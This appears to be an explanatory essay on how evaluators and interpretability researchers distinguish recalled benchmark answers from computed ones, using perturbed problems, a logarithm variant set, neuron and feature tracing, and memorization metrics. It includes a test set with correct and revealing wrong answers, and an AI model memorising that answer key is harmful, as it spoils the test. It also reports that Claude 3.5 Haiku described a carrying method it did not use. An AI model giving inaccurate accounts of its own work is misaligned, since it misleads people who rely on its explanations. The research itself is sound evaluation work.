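The wrong answers are more informative. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table were sitting together. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the variant, the three speak in a random order, and each must sit next to the person who speaks before or after them. Only two of the six possible orders work for each consecutive group, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated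 the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

After inspecting 20 errors, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or answers. The samples are small, and classifying the errors requires judgement. Still, giving the original question's answer to a changed question is much better evidence of recall than merely getting the changed question wrong. In a good variant, the recalled answer would be a specific, recognizable mistake.

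### Missing and irrelevant information

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) deleted the final question from GSM8K problems and found that 13 models still gave the original answer 20% to 37% of the time. OpenAI's o3 gave that answer 97.4% of the time with the question and 35.2% without it, and GPT-4o fell from 96.3% to 36.6%. The researchers suggest that the models had memorized the problems or very similar templates, partly because the reasoning looked the same with and without the question.

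Often, though, the question is easy to guess. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. Most readers would expect the question to be how much profit he made, and the answer is $70,000.

The scores fit quite well with models guessing the missing question. Without the question, each of the 13 models scored between 30% and 40% of what it scored with it. That would happen if the missing question were obvious in about a third of the problems, and each model solved those about as often as usual. Widespread memorization could produce the same pattern, but we might expect some models to have memorized far more than others. The study has no control for guessing, such as deleting the questions from newly written problems or asking people what they thought the missing question was.

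Sun and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences, this time with a control. Some sentences contained numbers, such as "He runs 60 meters each sprint", and others did not. Adding one sentence with numbers lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 63.5% to 47.5%, while adding one without numbers lowered it to 55.4%. When the irrelevant sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one, it scored 12.0% with numbers and 39.6% without. Longer text alone cannot explain that difference. The leading models' scores changed much less. At the same two-to-one ratio, o3 scored 93.9% with numbers and 96.7% without.

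Adding a clause that seems relevant but does not change the answer can lower scores more. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) found drops of up to 65% after adding one such clause. These results suggest that some models try to use every number in a problem, which works on most school problems. They are not evidence that a model has stored the particular problem, because the original solution would still be correct.

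### A variant set for logarithms

The seven questions below apply these changes to logarithms. The model must not have a calculator or be able to run code, and numerical answers must be within 0.001 of the true value. L is an invented function, defined for positive whole numbers by L(ab) = L(a) + L(b) and L(3) = 5.

| Question | Correct answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ln(e) | 1 | None in particular |
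| 2. ln(2.9) | 1.065 | 1.099, which is ln(3) |
| 3. log₇(343) | 3 | None in particular |
| 4. log₇(350) | 3.010 | 3 |
| 5. log₂(a) = 3 and log₂(b) = 3. Find log₂(a + b) | 4 | 6 |
| 6. Find L(27) | 15 | 3, which is log₃(27) |
| 7. Find L(6) | Not enough information | 8.155 |

The strict tolerance is essential. With the tolerance of 0.05 in *Beyond Accuracy*, a model that answered 3 would pass on log₇ of every whole number from 312 to 378, so the test could not distinguish between questions 3 and 4. A model that gave the value of ln(3) for ln(2.9) would also pass.

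Question 5 tests whether a model applies the false rule log(a + b) = log a + log b. Both a and b are 8, so the correct answer is log₂(16) = 4, while the false rule gives 3 + 3 = 6. The question gives the logarithms instead of the numbers because a model asked for log₂(8 + 8) could add inside the brackets first and avoid the false rule.

For question 6, 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, so L(27) = 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. No table of logarithms contains this value. For question 7, L(6) = L(2) + 5, but the definition doesn't determine L(2). An answer of 8.155 comes from treating L as five times the logarithm to base 3, which is only one of many functions that fit both conditions.

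Current models should be able to use an invented definition if the prompt contains it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, a 2026 study of redefined words, tested GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and describes a contract question that a model got wrong without the definition and right with it. Repeating a question is a poor substitute for supplying the definition, since 41% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors on the study's synthetic questions recurred in all ten attempts.

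The combination of passes and failures is more useful than the total score.

| Result | Likely meaning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 is right | A recalled value | Knowing the definition but being unable to calculate |
| 1 and 3 are right, and the answer to 4 is 3 | Recall of a familiar power, or a rough estimate | Rounding to a whole number |
| 1 to 4 are right, but 6 is wrong | Knowledge tied to the usual notation | Trouble following any new definition |
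| 6 is right, but 2 and 4 are wrong | Ability to apply the product law | Recall of a similar exercise |
| The answer to 5 is 6 | An overgeneralized rule | Misreading a + b as ab |
| 6 is right, and the answer to 7 is 8.155 | Treating L as a familiar logarithm | Assuming a condition the writer left out |
| All are right | More than recalled logarithm values | Recalled rules and methods |

Simple controls can test several of the alternative explanations. ln(2) is a good comparison for ln(2.9), because searching numerically for the right power of e takes about as much work for either. If a model gets many familiar logarithms right and many unfamiliar ones of the same size wrong, extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. A model that fails question 6 should also be tested on a plain invented rule, such as "M(x) is five more than x; find M(27)". If it fails that too, its trouble is with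 definitions in general.

The control for question 5 is log₂(ab), for which 6 is the correct answer. A model that answers 6 to both questions has not distinguished the sum from the product. The tester can rule out a misreading by asking the model to write down a, b and a + b before it answers.

One right answer may be luck, so the tester should use about twenty independent questions of each type. Each question should be in a separate conversation so that the model cannot use log₇(343) as a hint for log₇(350). The tester should also include a less familiar number such as 2.91737 as well as 2.9, and choose new numbers after publishing the set.

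A model could still get a perfect score on such a set by recalling rules, because rules work on new numbers too. For example, it could find log₇(350) by recalling the change-of-base formula and dividing ln(350) by ln(7). Question 6 includes the product law in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall it, but it may recall the method of solving the problem, because equations like L(ab) = L(a) + L(b) are common in competition mathematics. Replacing L(3) = 5 with L(3) = 5.37 changes the answer to 16.11, but the same method still works.

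## Examining how the answer was produced

A model can find log₇(350) with the change-of-base formula or by searching for the right power of 7. Testing it with new numbers won't show which method it used, because both still work. The model's written working may show this. Researchers can also measure the activity inside the model between the question and the answer, and alter that activity to see whether the answer changes.

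### What written working can show

Suppose the model writes ln(350)/ln(7) = 5.858/1.946 = 3.010. It recalled the formula and applied it to the numbers in the question, but the text does not show how it got 5.858 and 1.946. It may well have memorized ln(7). The value of ln(350) is rarer, so the model may have computed it by adding ln(7) and ln(50) without writing this down.

A tester can check whether the answer depends on the written working by changing a step and letting the model continue. If the tester changes 1.946 to 1.846, a model that uses the written numbers should answer 3.173. A model that still answers 3.010 either got the answer from elsewhere or corrected the mistake, so the test is more informative when the answer changes.

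Writing out the steps often makes a model much more accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on calculations from GSM8K solutions. Writing out the steps raised its accuracy from 33.3% to 89.8% compared with answering directly. When the task was capitalizing book titles, however, writing out the steps lowered its accuracy from 87.5% to 26.7%. Li and colleagues think that the model could recall well-known titles directly, and that spelling out the steps gave it more chances to make mistakes.

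Even good working doesn't prove that a model computed its answer, because it can recall a worked solution line by line. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that writing extra tokens also helps reasoning models retrieve facts that are hard to recall, because they use the tokens as extra processing time, regardless of their content. So a model can write a page of working before the answer "0" and still have recalled that ln(1) = 0.

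### Tracing wrong tokens to the training text

Li and colleagues also tried to measure the influence of memory on single tokens. Their method, STIM, requires a searchable copy of the training text, which is available for OLMo 2. At each token, STIM takes the 20 most probable candidates and ranks them twice, once by probability and once by how often they occur in the training text together with certain other words. The memorization score is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A high score means that the model tends to give higher probability to candidates that occur more often with those words in the training text.

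STIM calculates the score for three possible sources:

- local: the words immediately before the token
- mid-range: influential words earlier in the model's answer
- long-range: influential words in the question

In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appears in a list. It wrote "appearing 5 times", but the correct count is six. The local score was 0.81, against 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range. Li and colleagues conclude that the common phrase "appearing 5" influenced the model more than the list did. That may not fully explain the error. The model had already mentioned a tenth item in its working, although the printed list has nine, so its count had gone wrong before it wrote the 5.

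On GSM8K problems, the local source had the highest score for 67.3% of the wrong tokens, the long-range source for 20.0% and the mid-range source for 12.7%. STIM assigns every wrong token to the highest-scoring source, even if all three scores are low, so the shares would add up to 100% even for a model that recalled nothing. The 67.3% figure therefore doesn't show that memorization caused 67% of the errors, although the paper's abstract describes local memorization as leading to up to 67% of wrong tokens.

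A high score does not prove recall either. Small whole numbers are common in print and are often the right answer, so a model that computes could show the same correlation. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on versions with unusual numbers or formats. The second result fits the idea that the model falls back on familiar phrases when a problem is hard for it.

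The scores are still useful for finding mistakes. In faulty steps on GSM8K-type problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token chosen at random. Using the scores would save a human checker some work, but they cannot show how the model arrived at the wrong tokens.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each producing a number called its activation. Researchers can record these activations and also change them, which helps show whether a neuron affects the model's answer or just happens to be active when the model gives it.

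No part of the model is reserved for memory. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case in which one MLP first combines information into a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for Michael Jordan, and then retrieves the fact that he plays basketball. Because one MLP can do both, tracing an answer to an MLP does not show whether the model combined information or recalled a fact.

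The best-known account of how a language model computes a single sum comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute that has 30 million features, then traced how those features influenced one another when the model added 36 and 59.

Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum, starting with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 and leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5". Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so together the paths give 95. Lindsey and colleagues say the model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have.

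When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, and no carrying. Like the student J in the Singapore study, the model gave a right answer and a wrong account of it, though J's method was also wrong. The carry method the model described is sound, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

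Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but separately developed its own way of adding during training, without anyone describing that method. Anthropic points out that people, even neuroscientists, also don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

The last-digit feature is also active in text that isn't written as a sum. One example is a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers swapped the "6 + 9" feature for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. The new last digit matches 9 + 9 = 18, which is good evidence that the feature supplies that digit.

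Stored sums can also serve as intermediate steps. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows. The model then uses the 9 to reach 27.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these examples are among them. Even those pictures left out most of what the model was doing. The substitute model may also work differently from the original in places, so the swap in the original model is stronger evidence than the diagram.

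### Small rules in open models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in four open models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They gave each model problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activation with its activation from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the model's behavior on these problems.

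Many of these neurons follow rules that a person can recognize. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Others follow different rules, such as responding when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little support to 158, which together makes it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, but some matches are rough because they counted any overlap above 60%.

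To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. When the models made mistakes, they had relevant rules, but those rules gave the right answer too little support.

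### Addition on dials

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and described something much closer to a single method. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call this representation a generalized helix.

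To add two numbers, a model can turn each dial by both amounts.

| Dial repeats every | 36 | 59 | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The other dials help because positions on the dial for 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial for 2, neighboring numbers are on opposite sides, so 95 is easy to distinguish from both. The line distinguishes 95 from 195.

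Each dial position corresponds to a sine and a cosine, and a standard identity gives the position of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos(x)cos(y) − sin(x)sin(y)

In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings together the two numbers being added. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its real internal state for a number with an idealized helix. The helix restored 86% as much support for the right answer as the real state did, while a polynomial curve of the same size restored 37%.

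They could not isolate the step that combines the sines and cosines, so their use of the identity above is a hypothesis. They point out that earlier researchers could not isolate it either, even in a much smaller network that only did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) shows that that network's MLP contains the sine and cosine of the sum, and that the network uses them to score each possible answer. This is good evidence of a trigonometric method, but it does not show how the network combines the two numbers.

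The models also make mistakes that an exact method would not. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the dials may be one of several methods a model uses at once. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic patterns as one part of a larger mechanism.

The two accounts, "many small rules" and "one procedure with dials", may describe much of the same machinery at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to even numbers is responding to the dial for 2, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is responding to rough size.

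### Removing the weights that support memorization

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the research company Goodfire removed the parts of a model most closely tied to memorized text and checked which abilities got worse.

Merullo and colleagues found those parts by measuring curvature, which is how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights are changed slightly in a particular direction. Average curvature is high for weights used in many kinds of text, because changing them increases errors in all of them, and low for weights that help recite one particular passage, because changing them affects only that passage. They removed low-curvature parts from three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterwards,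 it completed 3.4%.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without one | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues give two possible explanations for the results in the table. The model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or precise calculation may depend on narrow, specialized parts that the model uses for little else. Such parts would also have low average curvature, even if they carried out a sophisticated procedure like the one with dials, so the table does not prove that the model memorized its arithmetic.

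One of the paper's examples fits the explanation based on specialized parts at least as well. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. After the edit, the model wrote the same working as before, including 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. It still got the small products right, which a model could easily have stored, and failed only on the longer sum. This is only one example, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit simply erased stored facts.

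Arithmetic may also be more sensitive to any kind of damage, because one wrong digit makes an answer wrong, while a model can make small errors and still get a true-or-false question right. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the edited model fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* places arithmetic among the abilities that mix memory and computation. In a passage that Kellogg (2025) reposted, Goodfire says the model has a learned rule for sums like 30 + 60, which seems to rely on parts of the model that also help it recite memorized sequences.

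Comparing the edit's effect on common and rare sums could help answer this. Among factual questions, the edit did the most damage to rare kinds of fact. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. If the model had stored its sums one by one, accuracy should fall much more on 47 + 38 than on 30 + 60. If it used a shared mechanism for all sums, accuracy should fall to a similar degree on both, after allowing for the extra difficulty of carrying.

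### Turning recall up or down

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal that distinguishes recall from reasoning. They recorded the internal activity of four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at the end of each question. Some questions needed reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and others needed memory, such as the capital of the United States. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

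direction = average activity for reasoning questions − average activity for memory questions

Activity along this direction separated the two kinds of question in English and Chinese and across several subjects. Adding more of it improved most scores on reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved most scores on memory questions, though some scores did not change. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro.

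The researchers also collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and for which the model's internal activity did not match the question's label. One was about the speed of a sound wave when its frequency is four times higher. The model had answered a quarter of the original speed, but after a push towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same. Overall, 21% of the answers became correct. This result is weaker than it looks, because accuracy on a set of wrong answers can only go up, and some changed answers will be right by luck.

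When Hong and colleagues reduced the activity along the reasoning direction, scores fell further on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers, than on GSM8K itself. A mild reduction slightly improved GSM8K scores. The researchers suspect that GSM8K was in the models' training data and that the models were partly answering from memory. But GSM-Symbolic also has larger numbers, so its questions may need more of whatever the reduction removed.

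The method has a basic weakness when used to judge a single answer. Hong and colleagues measured the activity before the model began its answer, and they used GPT-4o's ratings or the type of test to decide which questions needed reasoning. The direction may therefore reflect what a question looks like rather than how the model answers it. Because ln(1) looks like mathematics, the model's activity could well fall on the reasoning side even if it recalls the 0. The direction might also shift as a model learns. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, but argues that studying a single version of a model cannot show whether the direction persists after further training.

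### Do many small rules amount to computation?

Researchers disagree about what to call these mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization, yet they also describe the neurons as memorized rules, with a model looking up which patterns the input matches and adding up the results. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe similar models as having learned a complex mathematical algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also leans towards computation. It finds that models treat arithmetic like a function, in which one number and the operator determine how the other number changes, and takes this as a sign that they do more than recall facts.

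A hypothetical method, similar to Haiku's but tidier, shows what the two sides disagree about. It divides the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 bands of five and stores the range of possible sums for each of the 400 pairs of bands. To add 36 and 59, it places 36 in the band 35–39 and 59 in the band 55–59, so the sum must lie between 90 and 98. A table of 100 one-digit sums gives the last digit, 5, and 95 is the only number in that range ending in 5. Every pair of bands allows just nine consecutive sums, so the last digit always determines the answer.

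This method uses only lookups, yet it gets all 10,000 sums right, including those that never appeared in training, with 500 stored entries. If handling unseen inputs counts as computing, the method computes, and so does the person with Book B in Levesque's Summation Room, who also works from a table.

Those who call the method lookup have a good point about longer numbers. With three digits there are 200 bands, so the method needs 40,000 entries for pairs of bands, while Book B needs no new entries. A model that adds by many small rules may therefore be reliable on the numbers its rules cover and useless on longer ones, whereas a model with a general carrying method would still work. For someone reading a score, this difference in range matters more than whether the method is called lookup.

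*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps to predict the answer without fully implementing the correct rule. This is a sensible definition for a single cue, but several incomplete cues can together determine the exact answer. For example, a sum that is between 90 and 98 and ends in 5 must be 95. It is also hard to call a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 a lookup, because the model must first estimate the result, which is itself a rough subtraction.

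The working test is whether a model succeeds on inputs whose answers it could not have stored. It gives mixed results when applied to these studies.

| Study | Could the model have stored the answers? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, unusual versions of GSM8K | Very unlikely | Some computation, since the model still got 25.6% right, down from 82.0% |
| Lindsey and colleagues, 36 + 59 | Yes, there are only 10,000 such sums | Computation that uses stored digit sums |
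| Nikankin and colleagues, numbers up to 1,000 | Possibly, with about half a million additions | Computation over a limited range, with mistakes |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, numbers below 100 | Yes, 10,000 again | Computation, though the central step is unknown |
| Merullo and colleagues, arithmetic after the edit | Yes for the two-digit sums | Arithmetic and recitation share some weights |
| Hong and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic | Unlikely for the new numbers | A link between the reasoning direction and success on new versions |

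Correct answers to two-digit sums alone can't show that a large model computes them, because it could have stored all 10,000. The internal evidence makes computation the better explanation. A table of separate answers would not need dial-like representations of numbers, and none of its entries would also help predict the year of a citation.

A small model trained from scratch allows a stricter test, because the researchers know everything in its training data. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained one on binary addition and multiplication and found that it could answer problems it had not been trained on. They believe it converts the digits into an internal value, calculates with that value and converts the result back. Their work shows that a language model can learn to compute, but not that a commercial model does so on any particular question.

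### Beyond two-digit sums

Researchers choose short sums partly because the answer fits into one token, which lets them study a single step. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, or write a program to do the arithmetic. GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in 2024 or earlier, and most of the versions researchers examined are small. Larger models may add differently, and so may models that split numbers into single digits, as Gemma 2 does, because they have to put the digits back together.

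Researchers also need to know whether a mechanism found in bare sums handles the same arithmetic in a benchmark question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) investigates whether the same neurons work on symbols, word problems and code. It cites a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues that models solving word problems first form an abstract representation of the operation and then carry it out. If this holds widely, what researchers learn from bare sums such as 36 + 59 should apply to many word problems.

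No published study appears to examine what happens inside a language model when it answers a logarithm question, and findings about addition may not apply well to logarithms. Even for multiplying by 1.5, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix restored only 66% as much support for the right answer as the model's real internal state did.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model with the perfect ln score, has openly available weights, so researchers could look for the internal activity that supplies ln(2) and disturb it. If the model works out ln(4), ln(6) and ln(8) from ln(2), those answers should change as well, while ln(3), ln(5) and ln(7) should stay the same. If it has stored each value separately, only ln(2) should change.

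## Reading a score when some answers were recalled

Most people who have to judge a score cannot inspect the model's neurons. At best they have two percentages, one for the published questions and one for variants of them. With a few assumptions, they can use these percentages to estimate how much the model recalled. If the assumptions are wrong, the percentages may be consistent with almost any amount of recall.

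### From two scores to a share

Suppose a model correctly recalls the answers to a share r of the items and computes the rest with accuracy c. On a test of 100 items with r = 60% and c = 80%, it recalls 60 answers and gets 32 of the other 40 right by computing, so it scores 92%. In general, the score S is

S = r + (1 − r)c

If the variants block recall and are no harder to compute, the model has to compute every answer, and its score on them, V, equals c. Putting V in place of c and solving for r gives

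r = (S − V)/(1 − V)

A fall from 92% to 80% gives r = 0.12/0.20, or 60%. The same 12-point fall from 42% to 30% gives r = 0.12/0.70, or about 17%. It takes more recall to raise the stronger model's score by 12 points because that model would have got most of the recalled items right anyway. Recall helps only where computing would have failed, which is one case in five when c is 80% and seven in ten when c is 30%.

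The formula underestimates r if some recalled solutions still work on the variants. For example, a model with r = 60% and c = 50% scores 80% on the originals. If half of its recalled solutions still work on the variants, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% on them, and the formula gives r as 43%.

Harder variants have the opposite effect and make the formula overestimate recall. A model that recalls no answers could also fall from 92% to 80% because it makes more mistakes with longer numbers, and the formula would still give 60%. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test of 38 models on graduate economics problems, adding a red herring lowered average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, for which the formula would give 21% recall. But a stored solution still works after such a change, so distraction is a more likely cause of the fall than recall.

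The formula also assumes that recalled items are as hard to compute as the others, which is probably false for most tests. For example, ln(1) is one of the easiest logarithms both to remember and to work out.

### When the share cannot be determined

A model that can compute 80 of 100 items and has also stored the answers to 50 of those 80 would score 80% on both the originals and the variants. The formula then gives r = 0, although the model may have recalled 50 answers. A model that can compute the same 80 items but has no stored answers would get the same two scores.

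If we drop the assumption that recall is independent of ability, the fall from S to V measures only the items that the model recalls and could not have computed. The share of recalled items, r, is at least as large as this fall. It can be as large as S if the model also recalls everything it could have computed. A fall from 92% to 80% is therefore consistent with any r from 12% to 92%, and a fall from 42% to 30% with any r from 12% to 42%.

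For most purposes the fall in score is more useful than r. In both examples, the model got 12 items in 100 right only because it recalled the answers, and the variant score better predicts how it will do on new questions. Someone choosing a model to calculate unfamiliar logarithms needs to know c but usually doesn't need to know r.

Estimates of r also become unstable when scores are near 100%, because the formula then divides by a very small number. For o1-mini's MATH-Perturb scores of 94.3% and 95.0%, which differ by about two problems in 279, the formula gives an impossible r of −14%.

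### Measures of memorization

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a measure from the same kind of comparison in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. Suppose A says "B is a liar" and B says "A and I both tell the truth". If B were truthful, A would be too, but then A's statement would make B a liar. So B lies and A tells the truth. If B instead says "A and I are of different kinds", then A lies and B tells the truth. A model that recognizes the puzzle without working through it will give the original answer to the changed puzzle.

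The measure, called LiMem, is

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio) = (correct − consistently correct)/total

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after a small change. If a model solves 92 of 100 puzzles and still solves 80 of those after the change, LiMem is 12%, because the model lost 12 of the 100. LiMem is also 12% for a model that solves 42 and still solves 30 of those, so it corresponds to the fall in the score and not to r.

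Xie and colleagues warn that a low LiMem is evidence of reasoning only if accuracy is high, since a model that solves nothing also gets zero. A model can also get a high LiMem without recalling anything. If it has an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, it would solve about 80 of 100 originals and, by chance, fail the variants of 16 of those, for a LiMem of 16%. To correct for this, a tester can count the reverse cases, in which the model solves only the variant. Random slips should produce about as many of these, 16 in this example, whereas recall produces more cases in which the model solves only the original.

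For their main experiments, Xie and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini extra training on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size (number of people). LiMem reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. The training also made the models better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on one size generally improved accuracy on others, even when the training examples contained only answers. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so stored answers cannot account for success on new ones.

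Memorization and generalization rose together in Llama 3 8B as training went on. LiMem increased, even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved training puzzles after they were changed. A made-up example shows how both can happen. Early on, a model might solve 40% of its training puzzles and fail three fifths of those when they are changed, which gives a LiMem of 24% and leaves 16% consistently solved. Later it might solve all of them and fail half when they are changed, so LiMem and the consistently solved share would both be 50%. A high LiMem is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot reason.

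LiMem also depends on how the puzzles are changed. When the puzzles redefined knights as people who always lie, Llama 3 8B's LiMem was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suspect that models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition. If so, this is a general association from training, which could affect the model's answers even on a puzzle it had never seen.

*Finding Memo*, the 2025 study of repeated and varied names, reports accuracy in four cases rather than a single index. The cases differ in whether names vary or repeat in training and in testing. Models trained on varied names and tested on repeated ones did better than models trained on repeated names and tested on varied ones, and training on repeated names brought little gain on new names. But a familiar name does not reveal the answer to a mathematics problem, so the design measures the effect of familiar wording more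 than the recall of answers. The paper's abstract also seems inconsistent, since it describes the gains as largest where names repeat, although the largest gain it reports came where they varied.

Researchers who propose newer measures of consistency do not attribute inconsistency to memory. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) proposes an Epistemic Stability Index, which compares a model's judgments across related tasks. The paper reports that models often write a proof containing a faulty step and then reject the same step when shown it alone. A model can evidently be inconsistent without having seen either question before.

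### What recall does to comparisons

If two models recall the same share of a test, the gap between their scores is

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − r)(c₁ − c₂)

If models recall 80% of the answers (r = 80%), as might happen on the ten-item logarithm test, a model that correctly computes half of the remaining answers scores 90%, and one that correctly computes nine tenths of them scores 98%. The 40-point difference in ability shrinks to an 8-point difference in scores, which is one way a ceiling effect arises.

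Arkoudas and Batzoglou give an example of how much a test can hide when models' scores are bunched together. They compared scores on MATH-500 with scores on one of their own tasks, in which models write short logical proofs that a program checks.

| Model | MATH-500 | Proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |

DeepSeek 3.1 is half a point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on one test and 45 points behind on the other. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a reported 99.5% on AIME 2025, consistently ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models on the proof tasks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that tests like theirs measure reasoning better because stored knowledge helps less. They may be right, but writing proofs in an unfamiliar notation is also a different skill from finding a number, so a drop in rank does not show that a model had recalled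 its numerical answers.

They also distinguish a test on which the best two or three models score about 95% from one on which most models score above 90%. The first can still separate weaker models from one another, but the second is of little use for comparing any models.

Unequal recall can reverse a ranking. If model A recalls 60% of the answers and computes the rest with 60% accuracy, it scores 84%. If model B recalls 10% and computes the rest with 75% accuracy, it scores 77.5%. A leads on the published test, but on new questions B would lead by 15 points.

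Recall can distort comparisons between operators in the same way. Suppose a model recalls 20% of the subtractions on a test and computes the rest with 90% accuracy, for a score of 92%. If it recalls 95% of the logarithms and computes the rest with only 20% accuracy, it scores 96% on them. Logarithms would then look easier than subtraction. The ranking in *Beyond Accuracy* may be distorted like this, since single-digit inputs leave few distinct logarithms to remember. Giving every operator equally unfamiliar inputs would make the comparison fairer.

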